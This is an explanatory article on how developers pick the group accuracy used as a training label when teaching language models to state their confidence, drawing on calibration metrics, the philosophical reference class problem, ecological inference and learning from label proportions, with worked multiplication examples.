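# Choosing the Reference Class for Confidence Targets in Training AI Self-Reports

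## What is a confidence target, and why take it from a group?

A confidence target is the number a developer uses as the training label when teaching a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to state how likely its answer is to be right. When a model answers a question and adds "80% confident", it is making a statement about itself, called a self-report. A good self-report helps the reader decide which answers to check. Without special training, models tend to overstate their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from three models and found confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, with high confidence reported even for wrong answers.

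Training can correct this, but the examples need to be labeled with the probability that the model answers correctly, which nobody can observe. A grader can only check whether a particular answer is correct. So developers often measure the model's accuracy over a group of questions and use it as the label for every question in the group. Philosophers and statisticians call such a group a reference class, meaning a set of cases in which the observed frequency of an outcome serves as its probability in a single case. Any question belongs to many groups with different accuracies, so the label depends on which group the developer picks.

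### How a model learns to state a number

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the basic format, using OpenAI's GPT-3. The method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer asks the model a question, such as "What is 952 − 55?", records its answer, 897, and appends a label, such as "Confidence: 61%". Training adjusts the model's weights so that the label's tokens become more probable after that question and answer. After thousands of such examples with different labels, the model can produce its own confidence number for a new question.

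Each example has to use the model's own answer, even when it is wrong, because the label is about this model's reliability. Human confidence would be a poor guide because GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people at products like 2 × 3 × 7. Some developers also train the model only on the confidence number. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), only the confidence statement counts towards the training loss, and the reasoning and the answer stay unconstrained.

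Recent work also uses "confidence target" in a second sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions name a threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 0.9. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow such thresholds. The user sets the threshold, which can be the same for every question. It is not an estimate of how reliable any particular answer is, so it doesn't determine what label a training example should carry.

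### Scoring a stated confidence

Calibration and discrimination make a self-report useful. Calibration means that a fraction *p* of the answers given confidence *p* are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can be calibrated and still have no discrimination, as a small invented example shows.

In this example, ten answers come in two batches of five. Batch A has four right answers and batch B has two, so six of the ten are right. Three models gave these same ten answers but with different confidence.

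| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on batch A, 40% on batch B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 90% on batch A, 70% on batch B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the last row, 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, as are 40% of those given with 70% confidence. The gaps are 10 and 30 points and the bins are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.20. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can calculate the underlying quantity directly, so researchers pool answers with similar confidence and compare averages.

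The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the first row, each of the six right answers contributes (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.6² = 0.36, for a mean of 0.24. The score depends on both properties. The model in the second row beats the flat 60% because it sorts the answers better, while the model in the last row sorts them equally well but loses that advantage through overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for commercial models on a private test, ranging from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

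AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the model in the second row, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. If every answer has the same confidence, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

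Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same flat 60% to argue that calibration alone is not enough. They give typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

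Calibration also depends on which questions are in the test, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues in general form. The model that always states 60% has an ECE of zero only on a mix of questions where it gets 60% right. On harder questions, of which it gets 30% right, its ECE is 0.30. The choice of questions therefore affects measured calibration even when no one uses an accuracy as a label.

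### Why the label is a problem

In the earlier training example, 952 − 55 = 897, the answer is correct, so the grade is 1. We can't tell from that grade whether the label should be "61%" or "95%". Wang and colleagues say that the true probability of correctness "is not observed directly" and has to be estimated.

One way out is to skip the label and train on the grade. Suppose for the moment that an answer has some probability *q* of being right, and the model states *p*. Its expected Brier score is

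*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on *p*, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating *p* = *q*. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If *q* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training loss on such a rule, and no one has to supply a confidence figure for any example. The loss takes the squared error between each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and the grade, weights it by the model's probability of producing that number, and adds up the results.

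Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce written labels. A developer could turn each grade into text, "100%" for right and "0%" for wrong. A model trained on those labels would learn to put probability *q* on "100%". If it then always output its likeliest token, it would write "100%" whenever *q* was above one half, and it would never write "70%". (This is an inference from how the training loss works, not an experimental result.) Accuracy measured over many answers provides the intermediate numbers that single grades lack. Lin and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning less principled than reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, and say they chose it partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

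### Outcomes seen and totals only

How much choice of group a developer has depends on which grading results are available. In some projects, the developer has a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, though still no probability (*outcomes seen*). In others, the developer knows only how many answers in each group were correct (*totals only*).

Researchers who train models to state their confidence can usually check whether each answer is correct. Mathematics problems, for example, come with reference answers, so a program can mark thousands of attempts individually. Lin and colleagues also had a true-or-false grade for each answer, and they trained GPT-3 on those grades for a comparison method in the same study. They chose to use group accuracies for the stated percentages even though individual grades were available.

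The case where only totals are available arises when someone else holds the grades for individual answers. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, comes close. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, marks every answer but publishes only 10% of the questions, to keep the rest out of training data, and reports results by domain (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An outsider can mark answers to the 600 public questions, but the company warns that this sample is too small for reliable results on a single domain. For a figure on law or health, the outsider has to rely on the published score, without knowing which questions the model got right. Because the outsider also lacks the hidden questions, they could use the score as a label only by attaching it to other questions on the same subject.

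Online advertising is a clearer example than language models. The click happens on one company's website and the purchase on another's, and the available interfaces give advertising firms only aggregate data across sites. A firm knows what share of a batch of clicks led to a sale, but not which ones. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies training under this restriction and lists privacy law, the cost of labelling and instruments too coarse to label single items among its causes. Any of these could also affect a language model. For example, a hospital might have doctors check a model's answers and release only the percentage correct for each department.

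The difference also affects testing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that measuring calibration takes a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example. A developer who has only group totals lacks the individual judgments, so they generally cannot compute an ECE, a Brier score or an AUROC if the model states different confidence scores within a group. They can still compare a group's average confidence with its accuracy.

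### Group labelling, and a thousand multiplications

The simplest way to get a label works in both situations. Let *T* be a group of questions. Group labelling gives every example in *T* the same target:

target for each example in *T* = accuracy on *T* = (correct answers in *T*) / (answers in *T*).

Lin and colleagues took *T* to be a type of arithmetic problem, estimated the model's accuracy from a random sample of that type, and wrote it as a whole percentage. But *T* can be almost any group. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) groups questions for fine-tuning by how consistently the model answers them when asked repeatedly. On one set of exam questions, a consistency of 8 out of 10 could correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, which then became the target, give or take a little random noise. In *Distilling Self-Consistency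 into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the group consists of ten attempts at a single question instead of different questions, and the target ranges from 5% when no attempts are correct to 95% when all ten are.

Li and colleagues object that labelling by groups of similar questions relies on the strong assumption that the questions within a group are equivalent.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-digit multiplication problems and gets 300 right. In 200 of them, at least one factor is a multiple of ten, and those are easy for it. The other 800 are hard. The two sets form a partition, a division of the examples into groups that do not overlap, and each group is called a cell.

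| Cell | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor is a multiple of ten | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| No factor is a multiple of ten | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All two-digit multiplications | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

If the developer takes all 1,000 problems as *T*, the formula gives 300/1,000, and every example gets the label 30%. The correct examples "10 × 10 = 100" and "47 × 83 = 3,901" both get 30%, and so would the incorrect "47 × 83 = 3,891". Lin and colleagues used 10 × 10 to illustrate this weakness in their own method, and accepted such labels as suboptimal but good enough for their purposes.

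The model answers 30% of the 1,000 problems correctly, so if it stated 30% confidence every time, it would have an ECE of zero on this set and an AUROC of 0.50. That label looks far too low for 10 × 10 only if we think to sort the problems by whether a factor is a multiple of ten, which changes the label to 90%. We could also group 10 × 10 with the squares, or with the problems in which both factors are multiples of ten, and each group has its own accuracy. The formula doesn't specify how to choose *T*. A developer who can see the outcomes can try different sortings of the 1,000 graded answers and find the gap between 90% and 15%. The totals alone don't reveal this gap, because the model would also get 300 out of 1,000 if every kind of multiplication were equally hard for it.

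## Does a single question have its own probability of being answered correctly?

A developer could label 10 × 10 with 30%, 90% or some other figure, depending on which problems they group it with. If the question had a probability of its own, these figures would be estimates of it, and the developer would only need to find the best one. Philosophers have doubted since the nineteenth century that single cases have such probabilities. The data alone don't show which group, or reference class, to use. John Venn described this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866).

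*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) illustrates the problem with a drug trial. In 1991 officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, so the court needed an estimate for the earlier trips. Analysts based one on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. They could have used all smugglers at JFK, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or even toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one. Each class would have given a different total.

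### Taking the narrowest class

Philosophers call the step from a class to a single case *direct inference*. If *c* belongs to class *R*, and a share *r* of the members of *R* have some property, then the probability that *c* has the property is *r*. Group labelling applies direct inference to a whole training set, with correctness as the property.

Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed the best-known rule for choosing *R*, which is to take the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Two-digit multiplications in which a factor is a multiple of ten are a narrower class than all two-digit multiplications, so under this rule the label for 10 × 10 changes from 30% to 90%.

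Most philosophers found this preference so natural that they hardly argued for it. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* argues for it on grounds of accuracy. Thorn imagines a population divided into cells by the finest descriptions available, with the frequency in every cell known exactly. Forecasters cannot tell members of the same cell apart, so they must give them all the same probability. Thorn proves that, among these forecasters, one who always states the cell's frequency does at least as well as any other under every proper scoring rule.

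For the Brier score, this follows from the earlier formula for the expected penalty, with the cell's frequency in place of *q*. On the thousand multiplications, stating 30% throughout gives an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 90% for the easy cell and 15% for the hard one lowers the average to 0.12.

The theorem needs exact frequencies, though, and narrow classes have few members to measure. A class that contains only 10 × 10, answered once, has a frequency of 0 or 1. Reichenbach requires reliable statistics, so we should stop narrowing the class before that point, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, considers "reliable" too vague to determine where to stop. Buchholz replies that for prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. This is sensible, but we then have to try out a class before we know whether it was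 narrow enough or too narrow.

Suppose the developer has graded only four problems that multiply a multiple of ten by itself, such as 30 × 30, and the model got three right. The label could be 75%, from this narrower class, or 90%, from 200 problems in the wider one. In *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, Wallmann (2017) argues that earlier answers to this kind of conflict, including one of Thorn's, lead to unreasonable probabilities. Wallmann instead proposes a Bayesian analysis of the data from the narrowest class.

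Wesley Salmon suggested stopping instead at the broadest class that no statistically relevant property divides further, which he called a homogeneous class. A property *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* within a class *A* if P(*B* | *A*, *C*) differs from P(*B* | *A*). The class of all two-digit multiplications is not homogeneous, because having a factor that is a multiple of ten raises the accuracy from 30% to 90%. The font of the question presumably makes no difference, so splitting by font would only leave less data in each class.

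Nobody can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, point out that finite data and computation are not enough to check every division. A developer can show that a group is too coarse by finding a split whose parts have different probabilities of a correct answer, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the group is homogeneous.

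### Alfred at the rodeo

All of this assumes that we can rank the candidate classes by narrowness. When we can't, they can give conflicting probabilities, as in the gatecrasher case, which L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. Many of the spectators at a rodeo got in without paying. In a version by Renée Bolinger that Roth and Tolbert quote, one spectator, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former boy scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we go by all spectators, 0.1 by former scouts and 0.33 by Canadians.

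Reichenbach's rule eliminates 0.99, since the scouts and the Canadians are both narrower classes than the whole crowd. But it doesn't settle whether to use 0.1 or 0.33, because neither class contains the other. The narrowest class is the Canadian former scouts, but Alfred is its only member, so the only data on it is the fact we are trying to guess.

(Roth and Tolbert also give head counts, and these accidentally solve the puzzle. Ten people paid, including nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one payer was both. That has to be Alfred. The case works only if we know the percentages and not the counts.)

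The two percentages don't restrict the rate in the overlap either. All Canadian scouts could have paid, or none of them, without contradicting either figure. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap in such cases and drawing no conclusion until then. Others have tried to reach a conclusion without that data, and Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* compares three methods. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed that the answer lies in the smallest interval containing both figures. Kyburg's rules for direct inference also let a more specific class override a broader one. Thorn and John Pollock each give a formula for a single number. Thorn does not apply the three methods to Alfred, but doing so gives the following results.

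| Basis | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|
| All spectators | 0.99 |
| Former scouts | 0.1 |
| Canadians | 0.33 |
| Kyburg and Teng's interval | 0.1 to 0.33 |
| Thorn's formula | about 0.05 |
| Pollock's formula | about 0.0006 |

Thorn's formula amounts to multiplying odds. Among former scouts the odds of not paying are 1 to 9, and among Canadians about 1 to 2, so the combined odds are 1 to 18. Pollock's formula also uses the rate for the whole crowd. Former scouts and Canadians both pay far more often than the average spectator, so under this formula being both is very strong evidence of having paid.

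Thorn objects that Pollock's method can give peculiar results. If 1% of all objects have a property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, the formula estimates that 99% of the objects in both classes have it. That would be right if the two memberships were independent pieces of evidence, but whether they are depends on the overlap between the classes, for which data are missing. Thorn defends his own number as a rational degree of belief and accepts that the true frequency in the overlap may be very different.

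A developer can often collect data that the rodeo's owner can't. The problem 30 × 30 belongs both to the squares and to the problems with a multiple of ten as a factor. Neither class contains the other, but a script can generate all nine problems with two-digit factors that belong to both, and the model can be tested on them. For a question about the date of an obscure treaty, the overlap of "treaties" and "events in that decade in that country" may contain only that question, so the developer has the same problem as in Alfred's case.

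### Is this only a problem for frequencies?

Hájek argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency also fail to give each case its own probability. On the classical view, for instance, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event happens. But Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, notes that two coin tosses have three possible outcomes if we count heads and four if we also record the order, and the classical theory gives no reason to prefer either list.

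Hájek argues that treating probability as a person's degree of belief avoids the problem only if the theory allows any consistent beliefs, and such a theory gives no guidance about what to believe. Once the theory requires beliefs to follow the evidence, someone has to decide which evidence counts. He suggests treating all probability as conditional, so that "the probability that Alfred paid, given that he is a scout" is complete and "the probability that Alfred paid" is not. This removes the puzzle about what the true number is, but we still have to decide which condition to use when we act, and Hájek is pessimistic about finding a general rule for that.

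Dawid, a statistician, discusses an example that is close to the situation of a language model. A student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam, and we want the risk that he fails. We could use:

- his failure rate in his other exams;
- the failure rate of other students in this exam;
- his own failure rate over many attempts at this exam.

Dawid shows that each figure can be reasonable for someone who regards the cases as exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any of that person's probabilities. The figures differ because they use different information. Karl's other exams are evidence of his ability but not of how hard this exam is, and the other students' results are evidence of the exam's difficulty but not of his ability. For a language model, the corresponding figures are its accuracy on other questions, other models' accuracy on this question, and its own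 accuracy when it answers this question repeatedly.

Repeated attempts seem to come closest to Karl's own risk, since they hold both the student and the exam fixed. Dawid still doesn't accept them as the true answer. If each failure hurts Karl's confidence and each pass improves it, his long-run failure rate depends partly on luck in the early attempts, so it is a strange measure of his risk on the first one. A language model's repeated runs are a cleaner reference class than Karl's attempts when every run starts from the same weights and prompt, because earlier mistakes then don't affect later runs.

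Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the limit that a frequency would approach as we added more detail about a case, but he sees little evidence that this limit exists. The more we specify about a person, the fewer people match, until only that person is left. He concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, and that it therefore makes no sense to grade forecasts by how close they come to such risks.

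He still thinks forecasts can be good or bad relative to stated information. A forecaster should use only that information, and should be right on average within every subset of cases that the information can pick out. Two forecasters who meet this standard with the same information must agree more and more closely as the number of cases grows without limit. But we could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases and still meet the standard, so it doesn't determine the probability for any single case. In general, no method can guarantee forecasts that meet the standard.

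### Can a neural network find the class?

Buchholz is more hopeful, and argues that some deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, can overcome particular instances of the problem. In ordinary statistics, describing cases in more detail leaves fewer matching cases, and a model with many variables then tends to memorize its data and predict new cases badly. Buchholz argues that some deep networks avoid this trade-off. They use very many features per case, which corresponds to a narrow class, and learn from many cases, which corresponds to reliable statistics. Some of them fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases accurately, which Buchholz connects to a form of Salmon's homogeneity.

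Roth and Tolbert disagree. They regard training as an automatic way of finding groupings, so the choice of class is still there, inside the network. Their evidence is that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual. If each network had found the right class for that person, the predictions would match. The objection is a strong one, because high accuracy over a population is compatible with many different numbers for one member of it. (Roth and Tolbert do think that making many predictions eases the problem, though not for any single prediction.)

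If the labels in confidence training are group accuracies, the developer has already chosen the classes, and a network that fits the labels well reproduces that choice. A network trained on individual grades can form its own groupings, and Buchholz's argument could apply only to such a network.

### Does 80% mean the same thing for everyone?

If individual probabilities don't exist, calibration may not give a stated number a fixed meaning either. Suppose that courts use a risk score to predict reoffending, and 80% of the people with a score of 8 reoffend, among both black and white defendants. Many writers on the fairness of risk scores then say that an 8 "means the same thing" whatever the person's race. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that this doesn't follow, because each person also belongs to other groups.

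Her example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age. Among people with an 8, the outcome happens in 80% of cases for white people and for 20-year-olds, but in 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women. A judge can't work out from calibration by race which of these rates to use for Emily. That seems possible only in examples where people have no characteristics other than race.

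The same numbers could apply to a language model that is calibrated by subject and by question length but not by language. A user who asks a legal question in French and reads "80% confident" could rely on the model's accuracy at that confidence level on legal questions, which is 80%, or on questions in French, which might be 67.5%.

A developer could respond to Hu by calibrating within more groups. She accepts that this may improve accuracy, but says that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. The cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong form a group of their own, and its scores will be off in that group. This part of her argument proves less than it seems to, because nobody can pick out the wrong answers before checking them, and Dawid's standard deliberately excludes subsets chosen by looking at outcomes. A user needs the scores to be calibrated in groups they can recognize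 in advance. Emily's sex defines such a group, so this objection doesn't apply to Hu's example.

Hu also points out that if we knew the right class for each person, we wouldn't need the reassurance. We could look up the frequency in that class and ignore the score.

### Three readings of "the probability that this answer is correct"

Many systems can run a language model with deterministic decoding, which always chooses the likeliest next token. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the same question then always gets the same answer, and that answer is right or wrong. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore come from repeated samples, similar questions, or someone's limited knowledge. The following comparison is based on Dawid's distinctions and uses invented results for the model.

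Suppose a model is asked for 47 × 83, which is 3,901. With deterministic decoding, it always answers 3,891. With random sampling, where the program draws each token according to the model's probabilities, it answers 3,901 in 40% of runs.

**Repeated samples.** Here the probability is the share of runs on this question that end in a correct answer, so the target is 40%. It depends on the wording of the prompt and on how much randomness the settings allow, and with deterministic decoding it falls to 0%. If a developer measures accuracy with sampling but releases the model with deterministic decoding, the targets describe a system that users never see. Every answer to the question also gets the same target, so a run that ends in 3,901 and a run that ends in 3,891 are both labelled 40%, although one is right and the other wrong.

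**Similar questions.** In this reading, the probability is the chance that the model correctly answers a question drawn at random from some class. This makes sense even with deterministic decoding, because the randomness is in the choice of question. Lin and colleagues' labels for types of arithmetic problem are probabilities in this sense. The target is 30% if the class is all two-digit multiplications and 15% if it is only those without a multiple of ten, so choosing the class raises all the same difficulties as it did for Alfred.

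**A state of knowledge.** A probability can also express what someone should expect, given what they know. A person who knows only that neither factor is a multiple of ten should say 15%, the class accuracy. Dawid makes this point about a violence risk scale with nine categories: if a forecaster knows only the category, the valid forecast is that category's reoffending rate. More information can change the probability. Someone could check the answer by casting out nines, which means adding each number's digits repeatedly until one digit remains. Both 47 (4 + 7 = 11, then 1 + 1 = 2) and 83 reduce to 2, so their product must reduce to 2 × 2 = 4. The answer 3,891 reduces to 3, so it must be wrong, and its probability of being correct is 0%.

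| Reading | What it uses | Target for "47 × 83 = 3,891" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Random sampling | 40% |
| Repeated samples | Deterministic decoding | 0% |
| Similar questions | All two-digit multiplications | 30% |
| Similar questions | No factor a multiple of ten | 15% |
| State of knowledge | Type of problem only | 15% |
| State of knowledge | Type of problem and the digit check | 0% |

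A coarse figure remains true when more detailed information is available. Dawid shows that, among cases with the same valid coarse forecast, the finer forecasts average to that forecast in the long run. In the multiplication example, a fifth of the problems have a 90% chance of being answered correctly and the rest have a 15% chance, which averages to 30%. On his account, a fixed, deterministic system can also have probabilities between 0 and 1, because the forecaster may lack the details that determine the result.

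For a self-report, the most natural state of knowledge is the information inside the network when it produces the confidence number. Developers cannot list that information or sort questions by it, but training on individual grades with a proper scoring rule, as ConfTuner does, uses it indirectly. The calculation behind such rules assumed that each answer had some probability *q* of being right. With deterministic decoding, we can instead interpret *q* as the share of right answers among all the examples that the network cannot tell apart. The loss then pushes the stated number towards that share. A network that picked up some trace of the digit check would give 3,891 and 3,901 different confidence numbers, while a label based on the question alone would be the same for both answers.

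The useful target depends on what the user wants to do. A user deciding whether to rerun the question with sampling would want to know the 40%, but one about to copy 3,891 into a spreadsheet needs a probability that takes that answer into account.

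## What can be recovered about single questions from group totals alone?

If someone else keeps the individual grades, a developer may know only that the model got 300 of the 1,000 multiplications right. Many combinations of accuracy on easy problems (those with a multiple of ten as a factor) and hard ones would give that total. Social scientists have long had this problem with elections, because districts publish their results but ballots are secret. They call the attempt to learn about individuals from group totals *ecological inference*.

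### Groups and their members can show opposite patterns

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic warning against inferring individual patterns from group data. It used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across regions with correlations across people. Among the nine census divisions, those with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.62. Across individuals, the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was +0.12. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the US. The signs can differ if immigrants mostly settled in regions where more of the locals could read.

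Race and illiteracy were positively correlated at both levels, but the correlation was 0.95 across the nine divisions and only 0.20 across individuals. The correlation across areas also depended on their size, falling to 0.77 when the 48 states replaced the divisions.

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between their members. For example, a developer might see that a model scores better on subjects with longer questions and conclude that the model should be more confident on longer questions, even though the longer questions within each subject could be the harder ones.

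Robinson traced the problem to the totals. A region's percentages depend only on how many immigrants and how many illiterate people it has, but the individual correlation also depends on how many people are both, which can vary widely while the totals stay the same.

### How far one total narrows the answer

Group totals rule out some possibilities. In 1953, Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a way to calculate the range that remains, which can be applied to the multiplications. The 200 easy problems could account for anywhere from 0 to 200 of the 300 correct answers, so their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. The 800 hard problems must supply the rest, which is at least 300 − 200 = 100 correct answers and at most 300. Their accuracy is therefore between 100/800 = 12.5% and 300/800 = 37.5%.

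In general, if a share *T* of all answers is correct and a cell holds a share *X* of the questions, the cell's accuracy lies between

(*T* − (1 − *X*))/*X* and *T*/*X*,

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. For the easy problems *X* is 0.2, which gives −2.5 and 1.5, so the formula excludes nothing. For the hard problems *X* is 0.8, which gives 0.125 and 0.375.

No method can narrow these ranges without further information, because every value inside them is possible. But each accuracy determines the other, so if accuracy on the easy problems is 90%, accuracy on the hard ones must be 15%.

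Small cells get wide ranges. For a cell that contains only 10 × 10, the range is 0 to 100% unless the model got all 1,000 problems right or all of them wrong. The total therefore tells us almost nothing about a single question. (Individual grades would help, although even they leave limits on what anyone can guarantee for one question.)

### Comparing groups with different mixes

A total from another group can add a lot if that group has a different mix of questions. Suppose the model also got 60% right on a test in which 60% of the problems are easy. If *a* is the accuracy on easy problems and *b* the accuracy on hard ones, then

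0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.3

0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.6

and the only solution is *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.15. Ecological regression, which Goodman proposed in 1953, extends this to many groups by fitting a line through their totals.

The calculation assumes that the model's accuracy on each type of problem is the same on both tests. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) explain the voting version in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*: white voters have to be equally likely to support a candidate whatever the racial mix of their precinct. This assumption is often doubtful. Suppose the hard problems on the new test are slightly easier than the old ones, and the model gets 20% of them right instead of 15%. The new test's total rises to 62%, and the equations now give 94% for easy problems and 14% for hard ones. Those numbers look reasonable, but 14% is below the model's accuracy on hard problems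 in either test. A larger violation can produce an impossible result. If the model gets 30% of the new hard problems right, the equations give 102% for the easy ones.

Information about the groups themselves can make the assumption easier to accept. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) emphasizes this in its analysis of when subgroup averages can be recovered. For example, a developer could compare only tests written for the same school grade.

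*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions and gives a range rather than a single estimate. It estimates Covid-19 vaccination rates by political party from US county totals. It assumes that the difference between the parties within a county and the effect of living in a more Republican county run in the same direction, without assuming how large either is. The estimated vaccination rate was 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the Duncan–Davis range.

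They supported the assumption with individual records for about a million people. They used the records only to find the direction of the gap, so the sample didn't have to be representative enough to measure its size. A developer could do something similar with the 600 public questions of *AA-Omniscience*. Those are too few for a reliable score in one domain, but they might show which type of question is easier.

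### Copying the share or matching it

A developer training a model's confidence needs a number for each question, not only an average for each type. *Learning from label proportions* is a branch of machine learning for this situation. The training data contain individual examples, but the only labels are the shares of positive examples (here, correct answers) in groups, which researchers call bags.

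Quadrianto and colleagues introduced Mean Map, an early method, in 2009. According to *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013), it calculates the average features of each class from the average features of each bag and the bag's share. The algebra resembles the two equations above, but Mean Map assumes that correctly answered questions look alike from bag to bag, which *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (2019) calls a strong assumption. The two tests above violate it because easy problems make up 60% of the correct answers on the original test and 90% on the other, even though the accuracy for each type of problem is the same on both.

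Most newer methods train the model directly, with a loss that uses the share. Group labelling copies the share to every question in the bag and penalizes each prediction for differing from it. *Proportion matching* instead averages the model's predictions over the bag and penalizes only the difference between that average and the share.

Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, show how the two are related under squared error. For one bag with share *s*, predictions *f* and average prediction *m*,

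average of (*f* − *s*)² = (*m* − *s*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)².

The left side is the copying loss, and the first term on the right is the matching loss. The copying loss therefore adds a penalty for giving different predictions to questions in the same bag. The table applies both losses to three possible models on the 1,000 multiplications, where the share is 30%. The last column shows the Brier score each model would get against the individual grades.

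| Confidence on easy problems | Confidence on hard problems | Matching loss | Copying loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0% | 37.5% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Copying ranks the flat 30% first, and ranks even the absurd model in the last row above the accurate one. Matching ranks all three equally because their averages are the same. With a single bag, matching rules out nothing within the Duncan–Davis range.

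Copying does the least damage when the questions in a bag have similar expected labels. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) derives an upper bound on the error from copied labels, and the bound is smallest for such bags. But grouping questions this way requires knowing which ones have similar expected labels, which is much of what the developer is trying to find out.

Matching benefits from groups that differ. If we add the test with 60% easy problems, a model that states one number for easy problems and another for hard ones gets zero matching loss only if those numbers are 90% and 15%. Copying does much worse on the same data. If the tests are the same size, the average copied label is 52.5% for easy problems and 40% for hard ones, so a true gap of 75 points shrinks to 12.5. Elzayn and colleagues' formula for this shrinkage multiplies the true gap by the variance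 of the groups' easy shares (0.04 here) divided by the variance of easiness across individual problems (0.24), a ratio of one sixth.

The good result for matching also depends on limiting the model. A large network might recognize which test a problem comes from, perhaps from its wording. It could then assign 30% confidence to every problem on one test and 60% to every problem on the other, and its matching loss would again be zero. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) mentions the general problem that a model can predict well for groups and very badly for individual examples.

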